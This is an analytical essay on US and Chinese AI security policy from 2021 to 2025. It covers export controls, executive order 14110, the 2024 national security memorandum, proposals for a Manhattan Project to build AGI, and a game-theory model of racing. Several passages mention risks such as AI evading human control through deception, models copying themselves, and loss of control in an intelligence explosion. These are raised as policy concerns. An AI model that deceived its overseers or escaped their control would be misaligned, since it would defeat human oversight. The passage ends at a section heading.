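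In one passage of its *Final Report Executive Summary*, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence qualified the word "race", writing that the race for AI supremacy "is not like the space race to the moon". It denied that AI was a single breakthrough like a stealth bomber, and borrowed Thomas Edison's description of electricity as "a field of fields". This description seems right for the AI of 2021, but it makes it hard to say when a country has won the race.

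### Three meanings of leadership

When officials spoke of leading in AI, they could have meant any of the following.

| Meaning | What the leader has | Can both countries gain? | Is there a finish line? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic share | More of the industry, the talent and the profits | Yes | No |
| Military adoption | Forces that use AI better than a rival's | Rarely, since strength is relative | No |
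| First arrival | A decisive capability before anyone else | No, if the lead is really decisive | Yes |

The State Council's industry targets are about economic share. The language of winning and losing doesn't suit these targets, because a country can lose market share and still become richer. The State Council itself invited foreign AI companies to open research centres in China and encouraged Chinese firms to work with leading universities abroad.

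Military adoption is closer to a contest. If China's forces find targets faster, America's are worse off even if their own equipment hasn't changed. A country can also lose a war while it is temporarily behind, so the commission had grounds for urgency even if the competition has no end point. But a military lead has to be renewed continually, and it depends heavily on training, procurement and whether commanders can trust the systems, as well as on inventing the best model.

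Arriving first matters because a small lead could become permanent. CSET's *China's Advanced AI Research* interprets "first-mover advantage" in the State Council's plan as an ever-widening gap between China and less capable nations, because AI should be able to produce better versions of itself. This idea, known as an intelligence explosion, is CSET's own addition. The State Council mentioned first-mover advantage alongside innovation and national strength, but didn't describe such a mechanism.

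Whether a country's lead in AI grows depends on how AI improves. Suppose AI capability doubles every year in two countries, and one is a year ahead. The leader's AI is always twice as capable as its rival's, so its relative lead never grows, and the rival can overtake it by finding a way to improve faster.

Suppose instead that better AI speeds up AI research, so that the growth rate rises in proportion to capability. In the simplest version, capability is proportional to 1/*t*, where *t* is the number of years left until growth becomes infinite. A rival one year behind has *t* + 1 years left, so the leader is (*t* + 1)/*t* times as capable. With nine years to go, the leader is 1.1 times as capable. With one year to go it is twice as capable, and with one month to go it is 13 times as capable.

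A year's lead is worth far more in the second case than in the first, even though no real growth is infinite and a rival might copy or steal the leader's work before the lead widens. A government that believed in the second case could reasonably spend far more to get there first. It would also want different policies, such as concentrating computing power in a few places and keeping results secret, which could easily slow the spread of AI through the economy.

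"Leadership" could mean industrial success, military advantage, or a prize that only one country could have. An official could cite China's industry targets as evidence of a race, add the military danger to make it sound urgent, and leave listeners with the impression that only one country could win. People who wanted a state project to build AGI, as some in Washington did by 2024, could use the same language, but they would still have to show that the race had a point at which one country would win.

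### Britain takes AGI risk seriously

By contrast, the British government said in its National AI Strategy, also from 2021, that it took the long-term risk of non-aligned AGI seriously. A non-aligned system has goals that differ from those its makers or users intended.

The concern that AGI might pursue the wrong goals does not depend on having a rival. If it did pursue them, a country would gain nothing by having built it first, and could be harmed just as badly by one built elsewhere. Leadership could help only indirectly, for example if the leading country used its advantage to do safety work that others would have skipped.

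The British position also went further than the White House's had in 2016. Both governments treated the risk as long-term, but the Obama administration had concluded that it should hardly affect current policy.

### What followed

China's government spent fairly little on AI research through the plan's flagship programme. ChinaTalk's sceptic puts this AI "megaproject" at $300 million and says it ended up funding dozens of small research projects. That figure excludes spending by local governments and other state programmes. Still, the megaproject looks nothing like a crash programme, and its funding was less than a hundredth of the down payment the American commission requested.

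Congress never adopted the commission's programme as a whole. It came closest with the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which subsidised chip factories in the United States. The commission had wanted these subsidies, as had many others.

The clearest step towards AGI itself in these years was in Beijing. According to the Jamestown Foundation, the city's government and the Ministry of Science and Technology backed a new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence in 2020. Song-Chun Zhu, a computer vision researcher who had returned from the University of California, Los Angeles, founded it to build "general intelligent agents" with core human cognitive abilities. So part of the Chinese state was funding AGI research three years before the country's top leaders first used the term.

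## 2022 to 2024: large language models bring advanced AI into security policy

On 7 October 2022, less than two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the US Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. A year later President Joe Biden ordered companies to report on their largest AI models, and in October 2024 he told the national security agencies to test and use such models. Over those two years, officials' stated reasons shifted from mainly Chinese weapons and surveillance to general-purpose AI.

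It is harder to tell how much officials' own thinking changed. In The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* (2026), Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that even before ChatGPT, officials "had conviction that AI was going to transform basically everything" and saw computing power as central to any advantage in it. If he remembers correctly, ChatGPT's release can't be the reason for the chip controls, though it may be why the White House turned to American models a year later.

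### The chip controls of October 2022

Three weeks before the controls, Sullivan explained the thinking behind them in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan at the Special Competitive Studies Project Global Emerging Technologies Summit* (2022). He said the United States used to think it was enough to stay a couple of generations ahead of its competitors in key technologies, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. The law firm Covington linked the speech to the new rules in *U.S. Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) and called the approach "technology containment".

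Unlike a fixed lag, a freeze puts the buyer further behind with each new generation of chips. If each generation is twice as fast as the last, a buyer kept two generations behind always has chips a quarter as fast as the best. Freezing that buyer at its current level would leave it with chips a sixteenth as fast as the best after two more generations, and the gap would double again with each new one. A freeze only works if the buyer can't make better chips itself, so the Commerce Department also restricted sales of chip-making equipment. The first Trump administration had already blocked China from getting the most advanced machines, which the Dutch company ASML makes.

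The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, gave its reasons for additional controls in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). It wrote that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and track its own citizens. It also noted that China had announced its intent to lead the world in AI by 2030, the goal in the State Council's 2017 plan.

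None of these reasons depends on AGI, and all of them could justify some restriction, but not necessarily one this broad. The bureau already had 28 Chinese organisations of concern on its list of restricted buyers, including four that it linked to supercomputers believed to support work on nuclear explosives. Rather than just add to that list, it restricted chips by how powerful they were, whoever the buyer was, and said it would presume against granting most licences. It argued that China had mixed civilian and military research so thoroughly that a seller could no longer tell where a product would end up.

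This is a fair argument for a broad rule, but such a rule also denies the chips to Chinese companies with no military customers. That is a drawback unless the real aim was to slow down Chinese AI in general.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, says in *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained* that some allies found the military justification incomplete for such a dramatic reversal of 25 years of American trade policy. It believes a larger and "mostly unstated" reason was the strategic importance of frontier AI.

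Sullivan's later account agrees with this, but what he said at the time is less conclusive. In the September 2022 speech he singled out three families of technology: computing, biotechnology and clean energy. He listed AI under computing, alongside microelectronics and quantum information systems. He could have given that speech whether or not he privately thought AI would transform everything. By 2026 he was defending the controls against a second Trump administration that had loosened them, so he had a reason to make them look far-sighted.

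The design of the controls is better evidence. The Wire China quotes Sullivan as saying that the United States kept selling China many chips for games and electronics while restricting those that matter for training frontier models. This is roughly what one would expect from officials who cared about large AI models, but it doesn't show that they were thinking about AGI. A government might want the best AI for its armed forces and intelligence agencies without expecting it ever to match people at everything.

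### Executive order 14110

Biden signed executive order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2023), on 30 October 2023. The order begins with concerns including fraud, discrimination, disinformation, lost jobs, weak competition and national security. Biden wrote that the speed of AI's progress "compels the United States to lead in this moment". Most of his eight guiding principles would also have made sense for the AI of 2016.

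The newer concern shows up in the definition of a "dual-use foundation model". This is a model with at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) that works across a wide range of contexts and is good at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or could easily be modified to be good at them. Biden gave three examples of such tasks:

- making it much easier for non-experts to build or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
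- finding and exploiting software flaws for powerful cyberattacks
- evading human control or oversight through deception

The last of these is a form of loss of control. In 2016 the White House concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligence should have little effect on current policy. In 2023 a president included AI that deceives its overseers in a legal definition that also mentions nuclear weapons. The definition covers models even if their developers have added safeguards for ordinary users, presumably because users can sometimes get around the safeguards and someone who stole the model could remove them.

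Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence, to make companies report on these models. They had to disclose current and planned training, how they protected a model's weights (its parameters) from theft, and the results of "red-team" tests, in which people deliberately look for dangerous behaviour. Until official guidance came out, the results had to include any tests of whether a model could help with biological weapons or copy itself. Companies did not need permission to train or release a model.

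Nobody knows exactly what a model will be able to do before training it, but its maker knows roughly how much computing power the training will take. So until the Commerce Department worked out better criteria, companies had to report any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, such as additions or multiplications. They also had to report any group of linked machines in one data centre that could perform 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second. A cluster of that size would take about twelve days to reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations at its full theoretical speed, or about a month at 40% of that speed.

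A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter per token (a word or part of a word in the training text). A model with a trillion parameters would therefore reach the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens, while one with 20 billion parameters would need more than 800 trillion. A model could easily be large enough to meet Biden's definition and still fall far below the reporting threshold.

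For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10<sup>23</sup> operations, a thousand times lower. The same cluster could perform that many operations in 17 minutes at full speed. Such a model might be unable to hold a conversation, let alone do most jobs. Biden's staff were evidently worried about particular dangers and didn't think a system had to be general to pose them.

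Computing power is only a rough guide to danger, and it becomes less accurate over time. Suppose researchers halve the operations needed for a given result every year. A model that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train today would take an eighth of that in three years, and its maker would no longer have to report it, although it would be just as dangerous. Biden told the Commerce Department to keep updating the technical conditions, which deals with the problem in principle. But each time officials lower the threshold, they extend the reporting requirement to smaller companies and universities with less money for paperwork.

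Biden used the same 10<sup>26</sup> figure in a provision about foreigners. He told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that might be useful for cyberattacks. So the threshold was also meant to help the government see what other countries' developers were doing on American machines.

President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, less than fifteen months after it was issued. However, the Congressional Research Service notes that some of the rescinded order's tasks resemble those in Trump's own order of June 2026.

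### The 2024 memorandum and the safety institute

The order also called for a national security memorandum, which Biden issued on 24 October 2024. CSIS calls it by far the most comprehensive statement of American national security policy on AI up to then. The memorandum deals almost entirely with frontier models and barely covers face recognition and similar systems, which defence experts had focused on for a decade. Officials told CSIS that they drew inspiration from early strategy documents on nuclear weapons and space. CSIS itself gives the example of NSC-68, which recommended a massive arms build-up against the Soviet Union in 1950, but says the comparison is imperfect because Biden was not proposing such a build-up.

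The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argued in its opening section that the government risked losing ground to "strategic competitors" if it didn't use AI quickly and safely. It said AI had gone through a "paradigm shift", mostly outside government. Recent progress had come from better algorithms, more efficient chips, more investment and more training data. These trends showed "little sign of abating", so AI might continue to become more powerful and more general.

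In 2016 the White House based its reasoning on how far AI was from human intelligence. In 2024 it instead looked at what had been driving progress and saw no reason for that progress to stop. This claim is more modest than "AGI is near" because it doesn't specify where the trend leads or when. It is also much easier to defend, and it was enough to justify testing the next few models.

The last step, about losing ground, is mainly about adoption. Sullivan launched the memorandum with a speech to military and intelligence staff, and FedScoop quotes him warning that without faster deployment "we risk squandering our hard-earned lead". That worry makes sense whether or not AGI is coming, because an army gains little from having the best AI companies in its own country if it can't buy software or has no one who knows how to use it.

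Biden assigned the testing to the AI Safety Institute, which his administration had created within the Commerce Department. CSIS quotes a senior administration official who called the memorandum a "formal charter" for the institute. The institute had 180 days to test at least two frontier models before their release, if the companies agreed. It was to check whether the models could help with cyberattacks, speed up the development of biological and chemical weapons, or act maliciously on their own. It was also to check whether a model could automate the building of other models with these abilities, which is close to the mechanism behind an intelligence explosion.

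The National Security Agency and the Department of Energy were to run secret tests for cyber and nuclear risks. These measures gave the government a far better chance of noticing a dangerous capability than it had in 2016, when the plan was to watch for milestones. If the institute found that a model could do significant harm to the public, it was to tell the developer and pass on any recommendations. The memorandum does not specify what would happen if the developer released the model anyway.

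### Why officials wrote about "frontier" models

The White House wrote the order's safety provisions and the memorandum's testing tasks in terms that an official could apply without defining intelligence or deciding whether a system was AGI.

| Document | What it applies to | How an official can tell |
|---|---|---|
| Chip controls, 2022 | Advanced chips, supercomputers and chip-making equipment | Technical specifications, destination and use |
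| Order 14110, 2023 | "Dual-use foundation models" | For reporting, the number of operations used in training |
| Memorandum, 2024 | "Frontier AI models" | General-purpose systems near the best scores on public benchmarks or similar tests |

There are strong practical reasons to base the rule on computing power rather than AGI. A company can check whether a training run will pass 10<sup>26</sup> operations, but it could argue for years about whether the result is AGI. The dangers that worried the White House could also arise before AGI. For example, a model that teaches an amateur to make a pathogen is dangerous even if it is bad at many other tasks.

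An official who based a rule on imminent AGI in 2023 or 2024 would also have had to explain why most of the field was wrong. The AI Now Institute, a research group very critical of AI companies, cites a 2025 survey of nearly 500 AI researchers by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Forecasts have moved a long way since then.

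AI Now gives another reason to avoid the term. It argues that companies promise AGI to attract investment, and that the promise makes their plans seem inevitable and the faults of current models seem unimportant. On this view, a government that organises its policy around AGI helps to promote those companies. The argument is a good reason to distrust a company's announcement that AGI is a year away, but it doesn't show that the announcement is false.

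Officials may also have had a less creditable reason for leaving out the term AGI. Those who expected AGI soon might have feared that saying so would alarm the public or encourage China to speed up. If CSIS is right about the mostly unstated reason for the chip controls, officials left an important motive out of a public document in that case. The memorandum also has a classified annex, which deals partly with hostile uses of AI, so its public text isn't the whole policy. But no official has said that this is why the term was missing, and the practical reasons are enough to explain its absence.

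A drawback of this choice is that a policy for frontier models never reaches a point where officials have to do something different, because there will always be a frontier. The order told the Department of Energy to build tests for "near-term extrapolations" of what AI could do, which was sensible but limited. But the White House never had to publish a date by which it expected AI to match people at most work, or say what it would change if that happened.

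### What officials said afterwards

Ben Buchanan was the White House's special adviser on AI at the end of Biden's term. He had previously worked on technology at the National Security Council and, according to CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024), at Georgetown University's CSET. In March 2025, Ezra Klein interviewed him for the *New York Times* in *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming* (2025). Klein took the time frame for AGI to be two or three years. Buchanan said the Biden team had been "building a foundation for something that was coming" after it left office, and that its successors would have to deal with it.

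Some of the memorandum fits this description of Biden's policy as preparation for AGI under another name. For example, Biden told agencies to build lasting testing capabilities and to send the president progress reports for at least five more years, well beyond the end of his term. But presidents often ask for annual reports, and a policy that would help to prepare for AGI does not prove that the officials who wrote it expected AGI.

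If officials did expect AGI in two or three years, voluntary tests of two models in six months look like a small response to a technology that might soon do most people's work. They may have lacked the power to do more. CSIS points out that the White House could do little to increase funding for data centres and power stations without Congress, and a compulsory licence for large models would probably have needed a new law. Or they may have thought AGI was likely, but not likely enough to justify using much political capital. Buchanan's remark about a foundation is compatible with both explanations.

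Two months earlier, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) had given a different account. Two days before Biden left office, its reporters described what his most senior staff had told them in private. The staff had some concerns about ethics, misinformation and jobs, but they explained every decision as a way to keep China from getting there first and, in the reporters' paraphrase, "basically said" that nothing else mattered.

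That sentence is easy to misuse because it is the reporters' own summary of conversations with unnamed people, and the word "basically" makes it imprecise. It also can't be literally true, since officials who cared only about beating China would hardly have put provisions on civil rights and workers' bargaining power in an executive order. In the same article, Sullivan warned that lethal weapons could spread to many more people, and he wanted Trump to work with China's leader, Xi Jinping, on a global framework for AI.

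The weaker claim that China usually came first when officials had to choose between aims is believable. CSET's Hanna Dohmen had reached a similar view in *The National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence*, writing that the memorandum was partly motivated by a desire to stop rivals like China from exploiting AI. According to CSIS, the memorandum does not name China. Dohmen based her reading on the public text rather than on anyone's private remarks.

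Buchanan's account and the one in Axios can both be right, since a government might expect AGI soon and also want to have it before China does. But the two reasons lead to different policies once the facts change. If China fell ten years behind, officials who only wanted to beat China to AGI could relax, while officials who were preparing for AGI would still have to worry about what American companies were building.

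### Safety and the race with China

In public, the administration presented safety and leadership as parts of one policy. At the White House's *Background Press Call on the U.S. Approach to Harnessing the Power of AI for U.S. National Security* (2024), an official said that the memorandum was meant to maintain "our edge over rivals" while building effective safeguards. In his launch speech, quoted by CSIS, Sullivan went further and said that safety would "enable us to move faster", because people are slow to try a system when they aren't sure it is reliable.

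He was right about some kinds of safety. A commander won't rely on a system that invents facts, so testing it makes it more useful. Protecting a model's weights also serves both aims, because it keeps them from terrorists and Chinese intelligence. The argument fails when a test finds a serious danger. If a model turns out to be good at designing pathogens, its maker must still choose between releasing it on time and spending some months making it safer, however much people trust the testing.

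A large lead makes the choice easier. A country that is twelve months ahead can spend three of them on safety and still be nine months ahead, but a country that is two months ahead would fall behind. On this reasoning, the chip controls were themselves a safety policy because they gave the United States more time. This is probably the best argument for treating the two aims as one, but it has two gaps. First, someone has to decide to use the lead for safety, and neither the order nor the memorandum directed anyone to do so. Second, the competitor an American company fears most may be another American company, and controls on sales to China don't slow that competitor down.

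The lead might also be short-lived. The Axios reporters who described the race as potentially existential also predicted that it would have no single winner, because other countries would soon match any breakthrough by doing their own research or stealing it. Sullivan told The Wire China in 2026 that the controls had given the United States a huge advantage in computing power, but that how this would become a lasting advantage in AI was "yet to be fully written".

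Critics attacked the combination from opposite sides. AI Now accuses both the Biden and Trump administrations of acting as "chief enabler" for companies racing towards AGI. It also says that warnings about existential risk encouraged the idea of an arms race and helped produce the export controls. The first charge has some support in the memorandum, which told the White House chief of staff's office to coordinate faster permits for data centres. The claim about export controls is doubtful for at least the 2022 rule, whose stated reasons were weapons and surveillance, not AI escaping control.

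The investor Marc Andreessen made the opposite complaint. He called his discussions with the administration in 2024 "absolutely horrifying" and feared that it would leave AI in the hands of a few large companies and stifle the rest. Sullivan remembered a much friendlier conversation, in which Andreessen said that a national security adviser should consider the benefits of the world's AI running on American technology as well as the risks. Sullivan thought this "a very fair point". Senior officials have rarely described someone from the industry making an impression on them, and this conversation moved Sullivan towards competition.

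The two aims clashed most directly over China. The administration was trying to hold back Chinese AI while asking Chinese officials to cooperate on its risks. Sullivan sees no contradiction. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026), he argues that it is too dangerous for either country to race ahead without talking to the other. In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans must keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Sullivan called this "the lowest of low hanging fruit" and said it took a year to persuade Beijing to accept it.

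## 2024 and early 2025: the argument for a state race to AGI

On 19 November 2024, a few days after Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, a commission that advises Congress proposed a national project to build AGI before China could. Biden's officials had mostly avoided the term AGI, but the people who argued for a race in 2024 and early 2025 used it freely. They also explained more fully why a state should want AGI first, so their reasons are easier to check.

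### Three proposals for a race

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, made the case in June 2024 in a long essay called *Situational Awareness*. He expected superintelligence to give its owner a decisive economic and military advantage, and wrote that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) think this passage captures the essence of the argument for racing, and add that the essay has reportedly been influential in American policy circles.

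Aschenbrenner's answer to worries about safety, as Rendall and colleagues describe it, was that the United States should build a healthy lead and "cash in" part of it if necessary, using the time to work on alignment, which means making AI systems act as their makers intend. It would then oversee an international safety regime from a position of strength. This is close to the argument that the chip controls were a safety policy because they bought time.

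Rendall and colleagues think the plan skips the hardest steps. America would have to reach superintelligence without provoking China into a preventive war. It would then have to frighten Beijing into accepting its terms, or else disarm and overthrow the Chinese government with acceptable losses. It would also have to care about a safety regime, and they see little sign of this in the second Trump administration. I expect most governments would find the last step difficult, because one that has raced for years out of fear of a rival will find plenty of reasons not to give up any of its lead.

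The proposal with the most official standing came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), though it could only advise. AGI was at the top of its 32 recommendations that year, according to the technology news site MeriTalk. In the chapter *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), the commissioners asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The executive branch would sign broad multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. The defence secretary would give the project's supplies a "DX" rating, which puts an order ahead of a supplier's other work.

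The commissioners' one-sentence definition of AGI contains two standards. AGI systems are "as good as or better than" people in all cognitive domains, and they "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". (A separate USCC list of recommendations has "usurp" instead of "surpass".) The second standard is closer to superintelligence, and a system that only equals a good professional at everything would meet only the first. Congress would have needed to know which standard it was funding, at least so that it could tell when the race was over.

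The rest of the chapter makes a reasonable case for competing with China in AI but gives little support to a crash programme for AGI. Its pages on chips, computing power and models don't mention AGI. The commissioners found the United States ahead in advanced chips, computing power, cloud services and models. They cited an estimate that Chinese chipmakers were about five years behind in mass-producing the best logic chips. Industry insiders put China's generative AI at least a year behind, and Alibaba's chairman said two years. But the commissioners also cited more than $150 billion of Chinese state-led investment in semiconductors since 2014, and analysts who thought that some Chinese models had matched GPT-4 by some measures.

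A country that is ahead may still want to speed up if it expects to be overtaken. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea to his colleagues, told Axios (2025), for example, that Americans should assume China could surprise them at any time and shouldn't rely on the intelligence agencies to warn them. This makes some sense, since a government with a secret project would try to hide it. But the argument doesn't depend on evidence about China, so it would be just as strong if China had no AGI programme, and officials in Beijing could make the same argument about the United States. It also supports much cheaper precautions, such as better intelligence.

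Axios asked Kuiken about the danger that humans would lose control of AGI. He said there were "definitely risks along the way", but that he would "take American democracy over the Chinese government any day of the week". His answer was about who should control AGI and did not address whether humans could keep control of it.

The Special Competitive Studies Project's *Memorandum for President-Elect Trump’s Transition Team* followed in January 2025. Eric Schmidt had founded the project to carry on the work of the National Security Commission on AI. The memorandum called for several Manhattan Projects at once, arguing that AGI "is not a pure hardware game" and the government could therefore afford more than one. Its plans included a large AGI computing cluster on a military base in the Washington region, with a general in charge and the president's AI czar overseeing it.

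The Special Competitive Studies Project offered more evidence about China's aims than the commission had. It named two Beijing institutes, including Song-Chun Zhu's, as national programmes that openly aimed to achieve AGI, and said the United States had no programme by that name. It also cited Xi's statements about leading the world in AI by 2030, but the source in the footnote is the State Council's 2017 plan, which barely mentions general AI. By the project's own figures, private investment in AI in 2023 was almost nine times as high in the United States as in China, though China generated about twice as much electricity. The two institutes are evidence that the Chinese state funded AGI research, but not that it was running a crash programme.

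The group also compared AGI to electrification, much as the National Security Commission had compared AI to electricity. That comparison doesn't justify a Manhattan Project, because other countries got electricity too. AGI would have to be more like the atomic bomb, and even the American monopoly on the bomb lasted only four years.

Others doubted that a state could run such a project. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) records a meeting in the US Capitol in September 2025, where panellists objected that the original Manhattan Project depended on secrecy, central control and overwhelming government dominance. They thought a centralised state effort would be infeasible and might do harm, because AI research was largely open, global and private. Kuiken had already said that the new project would work through contracts with companies,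 as the Manhattan and Apollo projects had. But in the 1940s the government was the only customer for an atomic bomb and owned the result, whereas AI companies have many other customers and own their models.

### What the case for racing assumes

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give a precise meaning to "racing". A government races if it makes its decisions about frontier AI mainly in order to reach AGI sooner than others. It avoids rules that would slow its own developers and tries to slow its rivals. They find four assumptions behind the view that a government should do this:

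1. AGI is technically feasible soon.
2. Whoever controls AGI, while competitors do not, gains a decisive strategic advantage.
3. A nation's security and prosperity depend crucially on who gains that advantage.
4. Some other state is racing to AGI, or is likely to.

Both of them also wrote the October 2026 paper with Matthew Rendall, so agreement between the two papers shouldn't count twice.

### Whether AGI is close

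In 2024 and 2025, the heads of AI companies gave the most quotable evidence that AGI was close. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that AI smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields could arrive "as early as 2026". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought human-level AI was "probably three to five years away". Both men run companies that benefit from such expectations, but AI capabilities were improving quickly, and many forecasters with no product to sell have since moved towards similar dates.

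James Fearon, a political scientist, raised a different doubt in a 2025 collection from RAND, a think tank that does a lot of work for the US military. According to Rendall and colleagues, he asks how anyone can "constructively define" a superintelligence that, by hypothesis, we can't yet conceive of. They reply that something can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. Viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, yet biological warfare turned out to be a real danger.

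They are right about the probability, but Fearon's question still matters for a government that wants to buy AGI, because it is hard to write a contract for something nobody can define. The commission's two standards are an example.

An early arrival date for AGI helps the case for a state project less than its supporters thought. The Manhattan Project took about three years. If AGI was that close in 2024, companies might well have reached it before a state project finished building its computing cluster, and the government's main decision was how to deal with those companies. A wait of twenty years would have left time for ordinary research and for talks with China.

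### Whether AGI gives a decisive advantage

The argument that AGI would give a country a decisive advantage is based on the labour it would supply. A country with AGI could run as many expert AI researchers as its computers could support. These researchers could speed up science, industry and weapons design, and some could work on better AI. Rendall and colleagues quote William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who think the world is likely to make a century's worth of technological progress in a decade if nobody agrees to slow down. A country that got far enough ahead might locate its rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a missile defence that stops every missile. The rival's nuclear weapons would then no longer deter an attack.

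Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that being first would be enough. If AI advanced through numbered levels, a country at level 30 might overpower one at level 15 but not one at level 29. A leader climbing one level a month (an invented figure) would need a fifteen-month lead. It would also have to prevent theft throughout, because a rival that stole its latest model would close most of the gap at once. They wrote that in 2025 AI companies were generally thought to be at security level two or three out of five, where level five means holding off a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. A rival could also train its own model on the leader's outputs, or attack the leader's data centres if it saw defeat coming.

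Sceptics including Fearon also object that even a brilliant design must still get through procurement and production. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who studied earlier general-purpose technologies and think AI is unlikely to lead quickly to military dominance. On this view, military strength depends mainly on large numbers of weapons such as drones, and robotics has progressed comparatively slowly. Fearon also argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces in ways that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome.

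Supporters of racing can answer much of this. AI might help companies fix their security. In an intelligence explosion, a lead of a few months could grow faster than rivals could close it by spying or building factories. We should also be cautious about claiming that there are things a superintelligence couldn't do; Rendall and colleagues compare us to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.

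An intelligence explosion is the strongest reason to think that a short lead would be decisive, but it would also make it harder for the winner to stay in control. The faster AI improves, the less time people have to check each new system before it helps to build the next one. This is a reason to doubt that any government would end up holding the advantage. A decisive advantage still seems possible to me, but much less certain than Aschenbrenner made it sound.

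### Who holds the advantage

If AGI did allow one state to dominate the rest, it would matter which state. The usual fear is that an authoritarian government would abolish free elections everywhere and make its rule permanent. Even if its leaders were mild, no other country would want to depend on their goodwill. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't dispute this.

A government can seek the advantage for its own safety without believing that its victory would be good for everyone else. But anyone who says the *world* would be better off if America won has to show that America would use its power less badly than a rival would. Courts, elections and a free press are good reasons to expect this of a democracy. But Rendall and colleagues note that an American monopoly on superintelligence could also help a dictator inside the United States. A race weakens the usual protections, because governments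 keep the work secret and the public can't easily object to what it doesn't know about.

The assumption also leaves out the possibility that no human holds the advantage. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, warn that reasoning similar to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" could lead officials to accept a double-digit chance of losing control.

### Whether a rival is racing

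Without a rival, a government could build AGI slowly, or not at all. The main evidence that China was racing was the two institutes and Kuiken's warning about surprise. In July 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued that nobody was in a real race to AGI yet. They said that governments were investing relatively little in cutting-edge AI, that researchers still moved between leading laboratories and countries, and that developers gave away the weights of many frontier models. The panellists at the Capitol thought that competition between companies was driving development more than any state was.

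None of this shows that China would stay out of a race. Its own statements and spending are better evidence, and they have changed since. A supporter can reasonably say that a country that waits for proof will start late. But if Congress publicly funded a Manhattan Project for AGI, Chinese leaders would have a much better reason to start their own, and American officials would then point to the Chinese project as proof that they had been right.

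The fourth assumption differs from the other three because a government can make it true by acting on it. A government that acts as if a rival is already racing to build AGI can cause that rival to start, whereas believing that AGI is feasible or decisive doesn't make it so.

### The payoff table

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum express the case for racing as a game between two countries, A and B. Each country either holds back or races, without knowing what the other will do. The first number in each pair in the table shows how well A does, and the second shows how well B does.

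| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If state B holds back, state A gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better for A in both cases, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 2 each, though they would have got 3 each if both had held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, a term Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon used in the title of a 2025 RAND report on the race to AGI.

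The table leaves out catastrophes that would hurt both countries. Suppose that both lose a further amount *c* whenever either one races, because a nuclear war or an AI that escapes control would also hurt the country that held back.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | −*c*, 4 − *c* |
| A races | 4 − *c*, −*c* | 2 − *c*, 2 − *c* |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back and 4 − *c* by racing, so A should now hold back too whenever *c* is more than 1. But if B races, A gets 2 − *c* by racing and −*c* by holding back. Racing is then better by 2 however large *c* is, because B's racing makes A lose *c* whatever A does.

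When *c* is above 1, A's best choice depends on what A expects B to do. Let *q* be the chance that B races. On average, holding back is worth 3(1 − *q*) − *cq* to A, and racing is worth 4 − 2*q* − *c*. Holding back is better when *q* is less than (*c* − 1)/(*c* + 1).

| Shared loss *c* | A should hold back if the chance that B races is below |
|---|---|
| 1 or less | No chance is low enough |
| 2 | 33% |
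| 3 | 50% |
| 5 | 67% |
| 9 | 80% |

Two officials could agree completely about how dangerous a race would be and still disagree about whether to join one. With *c* at 3, an official who thinks China is 40% likely to race should hold back, and one who thinks it is 60% likely should race. This is why claims about Chinese intentions carry so much weight in the American debate. (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mean only the order of their numbers to be taken seriously, so these percentages are illustrations.)

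The calculation assumes that B has already decided whether to race. If B sees what A does before deciding, A's restraint can make B less likely to race. Suppose *c* is 2, and B is 90% likely to race if A does. Holding back is then better for A as long as B is less than 56% likely to race in response, compared with 33% when B's choice was fixed. The higher limit applies only if B can see that A is really holding back.

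I also assumed that two racers are no more dangerous than one. If a second racer adds a loss of more than 2 to each side, A should hold back even when B is certain to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave open what a government should do if it knew that its rival would race no matter what, partly because human extinction may be much worse than losing to the rival.

### How large the shared loss might be

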